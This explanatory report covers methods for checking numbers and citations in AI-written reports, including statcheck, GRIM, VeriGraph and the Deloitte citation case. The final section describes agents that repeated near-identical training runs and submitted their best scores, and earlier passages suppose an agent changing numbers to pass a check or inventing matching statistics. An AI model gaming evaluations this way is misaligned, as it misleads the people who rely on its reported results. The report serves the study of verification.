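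In a paper on the bacterium *E. coli*, the blanked numbers were real. The text reported the measured growth rate of 0.4678 per hour, but the table omitted it. One table printed dashes in bold as the best result. On a more lenient scale, this paper scored 5 out of 10, while a baseline paper with no measurements or claims scored 6.

Some blanks came from a programming error. The program misread the commas in large numbers, turning 13,365,000 into 13,---,000. The error damaged 24 correct values in one paper before Ma and colleagues fixed it.

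The check also doesn't cover how the text describes the experiment. One paper listed Friedman-1 as a test dataset, although the code had used California housing data. Even if every number in such a paper matches the register, the reader will attribute the results to the wrong dataset.

### Data-to-paper: links from the text to the code

Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers*, applied the restriction to sentences. Their system, data-to-paper, guides language models through a study, from choosing a hypothesis to finishing the paper. Before a model drafts the results section, software gives each number in the earlier output a unique label. The model must then link every number it states to the matching label.

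For a number derived from others, the writer supplies a formula and an explanation, and software does the calculation. For example, the formula exp(0.405) converts a regression coefficient of 0.405 into an odds ratio of 1.5. A program checks that every number has a link and that each link matches the labelled output. If the writer lacks a value, it must write "[unknown]", which stops the run.

In a data-to-paper paper, a reader can click on a number to see the formula, table, output file and lines of code that produced it. A wrong link can still pass the check. For example, if the writer reports 86.7% for model C but links it to model B's accuracy, the link passes because the number matches the linked value. A reader who follows the link can see that it leads to model B's row, whereas a reader of a SAGE paper would have to search the records to find the mistake.

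The evaluation used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so its error rates are weak evidence about current agents, though the kinds of error are more informative. The system chose its own research question in ten studies, and eight of the resulting papers were correct apart from minor flaws. One of the other two had conclusions that went beyond its analysis, and the other had a faulty analysis.

Ifargan and colleagues also had the system repeat two published medical studies, ten times each. For the first, all ten analyses were right, but two papers misinterpreted the results. The second study compared several models for predicting how deep to insert a child's breathing tube, and the system made errors in 90% of its attempts. When the researchers asked it to compare fewer models, the error rate fell to 10–20%. The system also produced accurate papers on the original, broader goal when a person gave it two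 or three short comments per run.

The papers behind these error rates had no links, so the rates don't measure what the links prevent. The papers written with human comments had links, but Ifargan and colleagues credit the comments for those papers' accuracy. The links would probably not have blocked either of the two seriously flawed papers in the first group, because the faults were in the analysis and the interpretation. But the links could have helped a person find the faulty analysis, since they lead to the code.

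### VeriGraph: sentences with gaps for the numbers

In *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an agent analyses data by writing Python code, and it states a result by writing a sentence with a variable name in place of the value. For example, if a table shows that warehouse A holds 120 units and uses 30 a day, the agent calculates that the stock will last four days. It then writes "Warehouse A will stock out in {a_days} days", and the software inserts the 4.

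This operation is called *bind*. The software rejects sentences without a gap and variables that don't exist. A second operation, *infer*, combines earlier claims into a conclusion, such as "warehouse A should be restocked first". The final report may contain only claims created by these two operations, so a reader can trace each one back to the source tables.

*Bind* can still attach a value to the wrong description. The agent typed the words "Warehouse A", so the software would accept the same sentence with warehouse B's variable in the gap. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave misleading descriptions for a later judge or auditor to find.

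One of their example reports contains an error of this kind. It summarises 138,236 payments from *DABstep* (2025), a benchmark for data-analysis agents, and gives the range of fee rates as 10% to 99%. The values 10 and 99 come from the fee file, but they are not percentages. *DS-STAR* (2025), a paper on another data-analysis agent, calculates fees from the same files by multiplying the rate by the payment volume and dividing by 10,000, so a rate of 99 means 0.99%. On the average payment of €91.85, this part of the fee is about €0.91, whereas at 99% it would be about €91.

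Jin and colleagues measured traceability by having a language model split each answer into claims and judge whether the system's own evidence supported them. VeriGraph, running on a model with 8 billion parameters, had support for 87.6% of its claims. The highest figure for an ordinary agent was 78.5%, with GPT-5.4. The 14-point lead that Jin and colleagues report is over Claude Opus 4.5, which had the highest task scores among the ordinary agents but not the highest traceability.

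The measure may score VeriGraph too highly. The judge checks an ordinary agent's answer against the full log of its work, but it checks VeriGraph's answer against the recorded claims, which include the claims that make up the answer. The judge could therefore accept the sentence about fee rates without looking at the fee file, because a recorded claim also gives 10% to 99%.

An answer can also be poor even when its claims are well supported. When VeriGraph was trained without one of its stages, 95% of its claims were supported, but its score on a set of table questions fell from 73.6 to 6.2. The percentage covers only the claims an answer contains, so leaving out the main point doesn't lower it.

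### The costs of a restriction

Each derived figure needs a recorded calculation. If a writer reports the average of three accuracies, SAGE's program blanks it unless it happens to match a registered value or is one of the permitted combinations. Data-to-paper and VeriGraph are more flexible because the writer can add a formula or a line of code. But a formula can be wrong, for example if it subtracts the accuracies of the wrong pair of runs.

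Comparisons in words are harder to restrict. For example, the claim "Model C responds twice as fast as model A" is false if the recorded times are 1.96 seconds for C and 2.31 for A, because C is only about 1.18 times as fast. SAGE's program would miss this claim in the text because it reads only the tables. Data-to-paper would miss it because it checks numeric values, and "twice" contains no digits. In VeriGraph, the claim could be the conclusion of an *infer* step. A language model checked such steps during training, but no such check runs when the agent is in use. A stricter system could require the ratio as a recorded value and allow the word "twice" only if the ratio lies within a set range, such as 1.9 to 2.1.

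Restricting the writer could also make reports less useful. On open-ended reports, VeriGraph scored 3.3 out of 5 for content, compared with 4.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an ordinary agent. Jin and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the judge's preference for free prose, but VeriGraph's smaller model is another likely cause. An ordinary agent on the same base model scored 3.4, so the restriction may have lowered the score only slightly, although VeriGraph's extra training may have hidden a larger effect.

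Blanks need a follow-up step, because a report with dashes in its main table can't support the comparison the reader came for, even though it may be more honest than one with invented results. A gate could return the draft with a list of the blanked cells and require the writer to remove the same numbers from the text. For the *E. coli* paper, Ma and colleagues suggest filling the table from the register, which would have kept the real measurements. Each value in the register would then need a key giving its condition and metric, so that a program could tell which cell it belongs in.

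Generating more of the text from the records also reduces misattribution. In the warehouse sentence, the agent types the name and the software inserts the value, so the value can belong to a different warehouse. Another sentence in *VeriGraph* has gaps for both a payment code and its rate of disputed payments, and the agent's code fills both from the same row of a table. This prevents the sentence from pairing one payment code with another's rate, provided the agent's code selects the right column.

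The same method works for whole tables. In data-to-paper, the model writes code that builds the tables from the analysis output. Ifargan and colleagues inspected the ten papers for which the model chose its own questions and found that all the tables represented the results correctly, including those in the two papers with serious errors.

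## statcheck: recomputing reported statistics before publication

Psychology papers usually report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom and a p-value for each statistical test, and the p-value can be calculated from the other two. statcheck, a free program by Michèle Nuijten and Sacha Epskamp, recalculates the p-value and flags a mismatch. An editor can run it on the paper alone, without the underlying data. Some journals use it on papers by human authors during peer review, and researchers have studied whether this reduced published errors.

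### From a test statistic to a p-value

Suppose a study compares two groups of 15 people and reports "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05". Here, t is the difference between the group averages relative to the variation in the data, and 28 is the degrees of freedom, which in this test is the number of people minus the number of groups. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups do not really differ. Psychologists conventionally call a result significant if p is below .05.

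A two-tailed test counts differences in either direction, so

p = 2 × P(T ≥ |t|)

where T follows the t distribution with 28 degrees of freedom. Anyone with t and the degrees of freedom can calculate p.

*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) describes how statcheck works. The program converts an article to plain text, searches for test results in American Psychological Association (APA) format, recalculates each p-value and compares it with the printed one.

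When statcheck recalculates a p-value, it allows for rounding in the reported test statistic. It accepts "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05", although a t of exactly 2.0 gives p = .055. The reported 2.0 could have been rounded from any value between 1.95 (p = .0613) and 2.05 (p = .0498), and part of that range of p-values is below .05. It would flag "t(28) = 1.9, p < .05", because t could then be at most 1.95 and p at least .0613.

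Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, ran the program on made-up results, including these three.

| Printed result | Recalculated p | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| t(12) = 2.3, p < .05 | .040 | Consistent |
| r(12) = .34, p = .56 | .234 | Inconsistent, but not significant either way |
| F(1, 23) = 4.5, p = .23 | .045 | Inconsistent, and the result becomes significant |

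When the printed and recalculated p-values fall on opposite sides of .05, as in the last row, the mismatch is called a gross inconsistency or decision inconsistency.

A statcheck flag doesn't show which number is wrong. In the Association for Psychological Science interview *The Integrity of Psychological Research*, Nuijten compares a flagged result to "2 plus 4 equals 5", where any of the three numbers could be the mistake. If an author types F(2, 56) = 1.203 instead of 12.03, statcheck reports a gross inconsistency even though the p-value is right. The statcheck website therefore tells authors to go back to their statistical software to find the wrong number. A final check on AI agents' reports would need the same rule, because an agent that received only the flag could make the result pass by changing whichever number was easiest to change.

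### How common the errors were

Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight psychology journals. It found readable test results in 16,695 of them, with 258,105 p-values in total.

| | Inconsistent | Grossly inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of p-values | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Share of articles with at least one | 49.6% | 12.9% |

About one in seven inconsistencies (3,581 of 24,961) changed whether the result counted as statistically significant. The program can't identify which tests concerned a paper's main hypothesis, so some of these inconsistencies would not have affected the paper's main conclusion.

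The share of articles with an error depends heavily on how many tests each article reports. In the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, 9.0% of an average article's p-values were inconsistent, one of the lowest rates among the eight journals. Yet it had the highest share of articles with at least one inconsistent p-value, 57.6%, because its articles contained about 23 tests on average. Likewise, few long reports by agents will be free of errors, even if the error rate per number is low.

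Gross inconsistencies were more common among p-values that authors reported as significant (1.56%) than among the others (0.97%). Authors may round p-values down on purpose, or they may check a result less carefully when they hoped for it. Journals may also publish more of the papers in which a mistake produced a significant result. The data do not distinguish between these explanations.

### Journals that adopted the program

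*Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline in statistical-reporting inconsistencies* (Nuijten and Wicherts, 2024) compared two journals that had added statcheck to peer review, *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, with two matched control journals, the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* and the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. The study covered more than 7,000 articles and 147,000 statistics from before and after the first two journals adopted statcheck.

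Both inconsistencies and decision inconsistencies fell considerably more steeply in the journals that used statcheck than in the control journals. The controls matter because errors might have become rarer everywhere, for example through better software. Suppose, using invented figures, that the share of inconsistent p-values fell from 10% to 4% in the adopting journals and from 10% to 8% in the controls. Statcheck could then explain only four of the six percentage points.

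Even that difference could have other causes, because the journals chose to adopt statcheck, and editors who do so may tighten other reporting rules at about the same time. *Psychological Science*, for instance, had also begun awarding badges to papers with public data. With only two adopting journals, one journal's policies could account for much of the difference. The control journals were also an imperfect match. In the earlier survey, they had each averaged about 23 tests per article, compared with about nine in *Psychological Science*.

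The study also counted only statistics that a program could extract. If authors responded by moving results into tables, their errors would have disappeared from the count without being corrected. Nuijten is a developer of statcheck and so has an interest in the outcome, but she and Wicherts registered their analysis in advance, which left them less room to choose a favourable one. They call the result "preliminary support". Statcheck still seems more likely than not to have helped, because it flags exactly the type of error that declined.

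### The dispute over accuracy

The sharpest criticism came after a project ran statcheck on thousands of published papers and posted the results on PubPeer, a public website for comments on research. Schmidt wrote *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016) after the project flagged two of his papers. In the first, statcheck read 86 of 98 tests and flagged 18, of which four were real mistakes and 14 were false alarms. In the second, one flag was correct and 16 were false alarms.

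Most of the false alarms came from corrected p-values. Researchers who run several tests often raise their p-values to allow for chance findings. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, so .02 becomes .06 when there are three. Schmidt had used a different correction, for repeated measurements on the same people. It reduces the degrees of freedom before calculating p, but researchers usually print the original ones. He reported F(3, 21) = 3.37 with p = .053. statcheck used the printed degrees of freedom, got p = .038 and flagged an error that might change the significance of the result.

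For these tests, statcheck can flag a paper that properly makes such a correction, while a paper that wrongly leaves it out passes because its numbers match.

Nuijten and colleagues had acknowledged in their original paper that statcheck ignores corrections, but they considered the effect small because only 96 of their 30,717 articles contained the word "Bonferroni" and nine contained "Huynh-Feldt", the correction Schmidt discussed. Schmidt doubted these counts because two of the 49 articles in the developers' validation sample used Huynh-Feldt. If only 0.03% of articles used it, as the count of nine implies, a sample of 49 would include two or more such articles about once in 10,000 tries.

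One-sided tests cause a similar problem. They count differences in only one direction, which halves the p-value if the result goes the expected way. statcheck assumes that tests are two-sided, but has an option to search the article for "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional". If it finds one of these words and halving the p-value would remove the mismatch, it accepts the result. This fails when authors don't mention that a test was one-sided. According to the manual *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do*, it also fails when the result goes against the prediction, because the correct p-value is then 1 − p/2. The search also covers the whole article, so mentioning a single one-sided test could lead statcheck to accept a real error in another test.

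According to the website, statcheck detects about 60% of the tests in typical psychology journals, so many go unchecked. It usually misses results in tables, and a semicolon in place of a comma is enough to make it miss a result. Böschen tried 187 short strings and found that it missed results in many other formats, including those with square brackets, percentages or an effect size before the p-value. It also mistook other statistics for chi-square tests, such as "R2(12) = .3", which describes how well a model fits. His strings show which failures are possible, but don't measure how often they happen in real papers. He concludes that nobody should use statcheck to detect errors, and recommends more flexible programs, including one he wrote.

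The developers respond to criticism of statcheck's accuracy mainly by citing a second validation, Nuijten, van Assen and colleagues' *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017). According to the website, this study found that statcheck is 96.2% to 99.9% accurate on the results it extracts. Schmidt used data from the same study to argue that statcheck finds only 52% of errors and that only 60% of its flags are right.

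Both sets of figures can be true. Schmidt counted 1,120 tests, and the program did not read 435 of them. He estimated that it missed 27 errors in all. If errors were equally common in the tests it read and those it didn't, the counts were roughly as follows.

| | Real error | No error | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 29 | 19 | 48 |
| Read but not flagged | 5 | 632 | 637 |
| Not read | 22 | 413 | 435 |
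| All | 56 | 1,064 | 1,120 |

Statcheck was right about 661 of the 685 tests it read (96.5%), but flagging none of them would have scored 95%, because nearly all of them were correct. Of the 48 results it flagged as errors, 29 were errors, a precision of 60%. It caught 29 of the 56 errors overall (52%), and about 85% of those in the tests it read. Most of the errors it missed were in results it couldn't parse.

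Given these figures, a gate should probably list results that statcheck can't read as unchecked instead of omitting them. An AI writer can also follow a strict format more easily than thousands of authors can, so the gate could return any draft with an unreadable p-value and require the writer to label each statistical correction and one-sided test.

A false alarm does more harm in public than when only the author sees it. The German Psychological Society (2016) objected in a letter that a public flag damages a researcher's reputation before anyone has checked it, and demanded the removal of false ones. In *Statcheck response* (2016), which Retraction Watch published, the developers replied that they had clearly described the program's shortcomings and that authors could comment on the PubPeer reports. Before publication, a false alarm takes the author only a few minutes to deal with. Nuijten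 makes a similar point in *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics* (2018), an LSE blog post, where she mentions that her spellchecker keeps marking her first name as a mistake. Schmidt, too, thought the program useful for catching typing and copying errors in a manuscript that its authors had already checked carefully.

### GRIM: testing whether a mean is possible

*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) applies the same idea to averages. GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means", and the test works on whole-number data, such as ratings from 1 to 7.

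Suppose a paper reports an average of 3.47 for whole-number ratings from 23 people. The ratings must add up to a whole number, but 3.47 × 23 is 79.81. The nearest possible totals, 79 and 80, give averages of 3.43 and 3.48, so either the reported average or the number of people is wrong. For example, if four people skipped the question, a total of 66 from the other 19 would give 3.47.

When the answers of n people to k questions are averaged together, the possible means are 1/(nk) apart. For means printed to two decimals, the test is useful only when nk is below 100, because at 100 or more every printed value is possible. With 23 ratings, a wrong mean chosen at random would fail the test about 77% of the time.

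Brown and Heathers drew 260 recent articles from leading journals and could test 71 of them. According to the published abstract of *The GRIM Test*, 36 of the 71 appeared to contain at least one impossible mean. Some of these means may have innocent explanations, such as an unreported missing answer. Rounding can also mislead the checker. For example, a total of 114 from 16 people gives a mean of 7.125, which some software rounds to 7.13 and some to 7.12. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, discusses such borderline failures and misuses of the test.

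GRIM also works on a model's accuracy, which is an average of ones and zeros for right and wrong answers. Suppose models A, B and C each answered 113 questions. Model C's 84.1% corresponds to 95 correct answers. The typing error 84.7% would fail the check, because 96 correct answers give 85.0%. But the false claim that model C scored the misattributed 86.7% would pass, because 98 correct answers give that percentage.

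### Consistent numbers that disagree with the data

statcheck has the same blind spot. If a writer copies a complete result from the wrong experiment, the test statistic, degrees of freedom and p-value still agree with each other. They also agree if the analysis left out half the participants or used an unsuitable test. An agent with a code interpreter could even invent a test statistic and calculate a matching p-value without running an experiment. A mismatch, once a person has ruled out corrections, one-sided tests and parsing faults, proves that at least one number is wrong. A match doesn't prove that any of them came from the data.

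Comparing the paper with the result files can expose a copied or invented result, but it can miss errors that statcheck finds. For example, if a faulty script saves the p-value of one test beside the t-value of another and the writer copies both exactly, every number matches the result files, and only recalculating p reveals the mistake.

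## The Deloitte report to the Australian government: checking cited sources

Many reports rest on books, court rulings and web pages instead of result files, so a final check also has to cover their citations. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte had to correct a report to the Australian government that cited works that don't exist and quoted words a judge never wrote. Deloitte's staff produced the report with some help from a language model, but citations can be checked the same way in a report that an agent wrote alone.

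### From commission to refund

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations runs a system that automatically penalises jobseekers who don't meet the conditions of their welfare payments. According to *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the department's web page for the report, Deloitte examined this system from December 2024 to June 2025. The contract was worth A$440,000, and Deloitte dated its final report 4 July 2025.

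Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report's footnotes cited a book by his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor. He had never heard of the book, and its title suggested a subject outside her field. Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, an Associated Press story, quotes him as concluding at once that the book was either an AI invention or "the world's best kept secret". He found up to 20 errors in the report and alerted the press.

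Emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released under freedom-of-information law show that it received a journalist's questions on 22 August. Deloitte replied the same day that the errors affected only the footnotes and the reference list. Five days later the journalist sent more questions about an invented quotation from a court case.

The department published a corrected version on 3 October. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) reports that Deloitte had deleted the quotation and more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes. The new version also disclosed the use of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee. *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, a press release from the Australian Greens party, puts this at A$97,587, about 22% of the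 total, citing the Finance Department's evidence at a Senate hearing. In February 2026 the department replaced the report again to make further corrections.

In a letter of apology dated 14 October, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The firm therefore had a review procedure but could release the report without following it.

On 1 July, three days before delivery, a department official sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues" that included broken links in eleven footnotes. When department staff checked the references after the journalist's questions, they found that the sources behind all eleven links were real. The footnotes for the invented works had no links, so a program that only tested links would have flagged the eleven footnotes with real sources and missed every invented one.

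### What is known about the cause

Deloitte disclosed using AI for one task, analysing the welfare system's code. In a letter of 2 September, Deloitte (2025) told the Department of Finance that the employment department had agreed to the use of a ChatGPT-based tool for this work. Jacobs explains in *Deloitte admits AI hallucinated quotes in government report, offers partial refund* that Deloitte used the model to test whether the code could be mapped to the compliance rules. Neither description includes writing footnotes or searching for literature.

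It is therefore plausible to infer that a language model invented the references, but this is still an inference. Rudge called the disclosure a "confession" and said that his explanation was no longer just a strong hypothesis. Two footnotes also contain stray fragments such as "dewr.gov.au+2", which look like source labels copied from a chatbot's answer. But one of them leads to a real document, so the fragments don't show where the false references came from.

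Deloitte didn't answer when the Associated Press asked whether AI had generated the errors. An unnamed source told Tadros and Karp that an internal review had linked the problems to human error and reached no conclusion about the use of AI. AI and human error could both have been involved, because pasting in a model's references without opening them is a human error.

### Five questions about a citation

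A citation can fail in several ways, and the Deloitte report contains an example of each.

| Question | Example from the report | Who can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | A 2021 book by Crawford | A program if it finds the source; otherwise a person |
| Do the author, title and date match? | A real article by Terry Carney under a false title | A program, with a person for near matches |
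| Does the quotation occur in the source? | Two sentences attributed to a federal judge | A program |
| Does the passage support the claim? | Carney's article, cited for a modular computer system | A person, or a model with the passage |
| Does the claim keep the source's qualifications? | Orders agreed by the parties, cited as a judge's reasoning | A person, or a model with the passage |

The order saves work, since nobody needs to judge whether a nonexistent book supports a claim.

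A program can check whether a cited source exists by searching library catalogues, journal indexes and court databases. Six footnotes in the final report cited a supposed book by Crawford about Centrelink, the welfare agency. Requiring precise citations, as Microsoft's Critique does, would not have exposed it, because the footnotes already gave a publisher, a year and page numbers.

A failed search doesn't prove that a source is invented, because catalogues are incomplete. The department's staff marked about a third of roughly 140 entries for review, and they couldn't find the source for about half of those. Some of the missing items were invented articles, but others were supposedly government factsheets, which agencies often move or withdraw. When a search fails, the writer should have to produce the source, and a person should look at it.

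The report gave the right journal, year and issue for Carney's article but the wrong title. Another footnote swapped the first names of two accounting researchers, Miklos Vasarhelyi and Michael Alles. A program can compare the author, title and date with a catalogue entry, but it shouldn't count initials or a missing subtitle as errors.

The check also has to confirm that the details in each citation belong together. The report cited *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading case about an earlier automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, as "[2021] FCA 1019". That number exists, but it belongs to an unrelated migration case. Checking only that the number exists would miss this error, as it would miss model B's accuracy reported as model C's.

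Programs check cited sources more consistently than people do. Five footnotes gave the same wrong number for a report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman. The department's staff flagged three of them and marked the other two as accurate.

The report quoted two sentences about the evidence needed to prove a debt and attributed them to "Justice Davis", at paragraphs 25 and 26 of the Amato case. Justice Jennifer Davies's orders contain neither the sentences nor those paragraphs. A text search of the orders would check the quotation in seconds, provided it ignores differences in spacing and quotation marks. The search should cover the whole document and then compare the passage's location with the citation, because the report also quoted a genuine passage from paragraph 9 and cited it to paragraph 30.

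Deloitte cited Carney's article in support of a recommendation to build the system from separate modules. The journalist pointed out that Carney's objection in the article was to "excessive restricted conditionality", meaning overly strict conditions on payments. Deloitte replied that such conditions make a system inflexible, while modules would leave room for human review. By this account, the article describes a problem and the modular remedy is Deloitte's own argument, so the citation supports only part of the recommendation. A checker can't settle such a dispute by matching words, because the article and the recommendation both concern automated welfare, and has to read the cited passage beside the claim.

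Justice Davies issued consent orders, which give effect to terms that the two sides have agreed. A reader who sees a judge quoted on what the law requires will assume that the judge reached this view by weighing the arguments, so even a genuine quotation from the orders would have needed the words "by consent". A model can list a source's qualifications, such as who agreed to it, when it applied and how certain it was, and check whether the claim includes each one, but deciding whether an omission misleads the reader takes judgement.

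### Auditing the citations of research agents

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) checked citations in bulk. Research agents from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Perplexity wrote investment reports on 25 large American companies, following the structure of professional reports from two firms. The agents date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents, but the method still applies.

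GPT-5 extracted each claim with its link. A program then fetched the text of the linked page, and GPT-4.1 judged whether the text supported the claim. If the program couldn't extract the text, GPT-4o tried to find the cited source through web search. Haque and colleagues labelled links "not verifiable" if they were inaccessible, too general or constantly changing, and counted them separately from claims that the source didn't support.

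| Agent | Report structure | Supported | Not supported | Not verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Firm A | 86.0% | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| OpenAI | Firm B | 83.0% | 10.8% | 6.1% |
| Gemini | Firm A | 69.6% | 17.3% | 13.1% |
| Gemini | Firm B | 45.0% | 11.7% | 43.3% |
| Grok | Firm A | 53.2% | 34.1% | 12.7% |
| Grok | Firm B | 40.6% | 45.7% | 13.7% |
| Perplexity | Firm A | 75.6% | 18.5% | 5.9% |
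| Perplexity | Firm B | 81.0% | 17.2% | 1.7% |

The separate count changes how Gemini's results look. Its support rate fell from 70% to 45% between the two structures, which suggests that it made far more things up in the second set. But its share of unsupported claims also fell. If s is the supported share and n the share that nobody could verify, the support rate among verifiable claims is

s / (1 − n)

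Gemini's sources supported 80% of verifiable claims with the first structure and 79% with the second, so the drop came almost entirely from links that the audit couldn't use. Depending on what those links contain, the true support rate in the second set could be anywhere from 45% to 88%. Grok scored low for a different reason. Its sources supported only 61% of verifiable claims with the first structure and 47% with the second.

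An unsupported claim can still be true. One agent gave the correct number of Amazon shares but cited a page that doesn't mention it. In another case, the agent wrote that the British competition authority had closed an investigation in February 2024, but the cited page gives the closing date as 3 November. A writer can fix the first error by citing a better source, but has to change the text to fix the second.

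Haque and colleagues also tested the professional reports. These often lack citations, so GPT-5.2 searched the whole web for evidence on each claim. It found support for 75.9% of the claims in Firm A's reports, could not verify 19.4% and classed 4.7% as errors. For Firm B it found support for 51.1%, but the printed figures for unverified claims and errors are 2.3% each, so the three don't add up to 100% and at least one must be wrong. These rates can't be compared with the agents' rates, because finding a claim somewhere on the web is a different test from finding it on the cited page.

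Many of the supposed human errors were doubtful too. Haque and colleagues checked some and found that most came from rounding or conflicting sources. For example, the checker rejected a US$6 billion price for a takeover by Johnson & Johnson because a press release gave an implied value of US$6.5 billion.

The verdicts on citations depend on GPT-5's accuracy as a judge. Eight experts graded some of the agents' reports, and GPT-5 agreed with them on 80% of the comparisons between reports. But that test covered grades for quality, such as depth and coherence, not the verdicts on citations.

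Alfaqeeh and colleagues did compare a model's verdicts on evidence with human labels, and Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 95% of the traceable numbers and 36% of the unsupported ones. If a judge accepts a share r of the supported claims and a share a of the unsupported ones, an audit can estimate the true supported share π:

π = (accepted share − a) / (r − a)

If a citation judge had Opus 5.5's rates and accepted 70% of the claims, only about 58% of all the claims would be supported. A lenient judge could therefore make a report look better supported than it is. Opus 5.5 was matching numbers to result files, though, so its rates may not apply to checking claims against web pages.

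### When a source cannot be opened

A correct citation can fail a check because the checker can't read the source. If the source is behind a paywall, a program may receive only a login page or an abstract and conclude that the claim isn't there. The department's staff could not access a 2011 paper on employment services and marked the reference for review, although they had a link to it.

Cited pages can also change before anyone checks them. Deloitte cited a page of employment statistics up to March 2025, but by the time the staff checked it, the page had been updated to July. The staff accepted the reference and noted the update. A program that required the original title would have rejected it.

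Poor text extraction causes other false alarms. In eight of the eleven footnotes with broken links, the only fault was a space inside the web address, perhaps from a line break. A program can also drop a table when it converts a page to text, then wrongly report that a number in the table is missing.

When a link is dead, it can be hard to tell whether the page ever existed. One of the agents in *Deep FinResearch Bench* correctly valued a takeover at about US$35 billion, but its link to a press release returned a "not found" error. Haque and colleagues searched the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, found no copy and concluded that the page had never existed. They are probably right, but the archive doesn't save every page.

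A final check should therefore have a third verdict, "not checked", beside "supported" and "not supported", for claims whose sources the checker has not opened. If these claims passed, a writer could get any claim through by citing an inaccessible source. Treating them as errors would remove sound claims that rest on paywalled journals or confidential interviews.

When a claim is marked "not checked", the gate should search for its source. It can repair the address, look for an archived copy or try another edition, and then request the copy that the writer read. Ideally, the software that fetched the page has already saved it with the date and a content hash, which also helps if the page changes later. If no copy turns up, a person with access to the source should check the claim. If that fails too, the writer should remove the claim or tell the reader that nobody has checked it. The gate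 should hold the report back if a main conclusion depends on the claim.

Confidential records need the same care. Deloitte cited interview records "held on file", and department staff marked them as accurate, sometimes noting that the records were not public. The released table doesn't show whether anyone opened them. A gate should log who read each record and which claims that person compared with it.

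### Whether the findings survive new references

Deloitte and the department say the corrections did not change the report's substance. Deloitte's *Statement of Assurance* (2025), a companion document whose citations also needed correcting, includes a note that the updates "in no way impact or affect" its findings and recommendations.

This defence is somewhat persuasive. Many of the findings concern software defects and poor documentation, for which Deloitte could draw on the code, internal documents and interviews. Those findings don't depend on whether Crawford wrote a book about the welfare state.

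But Deloitte first made this defence on 22 August, before the journalist had asked about the invented quotation. Deloitte later corrected more than the references. According to a note in the corrected report, cited in Expansión's *La IA le sale cara a Deloitte* (2025), it amended its summary of the Amato case because the summary contained errors. Those errors matter because the review examined, among other things, whether the system followed the law.

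Rudge also objected to the replacement references. According to the Hindustan Times' *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report*, he said that Deloitte had replaced a single false reference with five to eight new ones. In his view, this suggests that the original claim was never based on any particular source.

The replacements that Deloitte proposed in August give his argument some support. The firm corrected the title of Carney's article, as one would expect if somebody had used the article. But it proposed replacing a nonexistent 2012 article by Carolyn Adams on choice and responsibility in social security with her 2014 article on the structure of the Australian information commissioner's office and a 2008 paper on regulation by two other authors. It looks as if Deloitte wrote the claim first and searched for support afterwards. The claim may still be true,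 but readers can't tell what it was originally based on.

Rudge went further and said that nobody could trust the recommendations, because an AI had done the core analysis. Whether they can be trusted depends on how well GPT-4o matched the code to the rules, which a person could test by repeating part of the work by hand. The false references alone don't establish that the recommendations are unreliable.

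The same defence came up in 2026 over a Deloitte report on merging universities in Western Australia. UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*, which summarises reporting by the Guardian, describes false references and wrong totals. One scenario listed costs of A$514 million and A$145 million but gave their total as A$399 million instead of A$659 million. The state government said it had been told that the errors did not affect the modelling or the conclusions. A citation check would miss the wrong total, but a program that adds up the figures would find it. Whether the conclusions hold depends on which total the model used, and a checker would need the underlying calculation to find out.

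A gate can test this kind of defence before anyone adds new references. The writer first links each recommendation to its evidence, and the checker then removes every source that failed. A recommendation can stay if it still has enough support from code, documents or interviews. If it doesn't, the writer must reconsider it as well as look for another source. The checker then asks all five questions about any new reference. The department could run this test on Deloitte's report, but outside readers can't, because many of the records are not public.

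## InnovationEval: accurate numbers and a misleading report

A report can mislead its readers even if every number and citation in it is right. The research institute Epoch AI found an example in October 2026 with InnovationEval, a test of whether AI agents could invent a new method of training language models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) presents the test, and an article of the same title (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises it.

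### The task and the reruns

Epoch AI chose a recent paper that neither Claude Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol had seen. The paper introduces Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each agent had to develop a new technique that beat a strong baseline, and Epoch AI compared the gains with SDPO's. The agents did everything from finding ideas to analysing the results, without internet access. Each could use 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to one graphics processor running for about four months.

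Neither agent came close to SDPO. When they struggled to make progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so runs with the same settings usually end with slightly different scores. Each repeat is another chance of a high score. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the agents then submitted the best result for each dataset.

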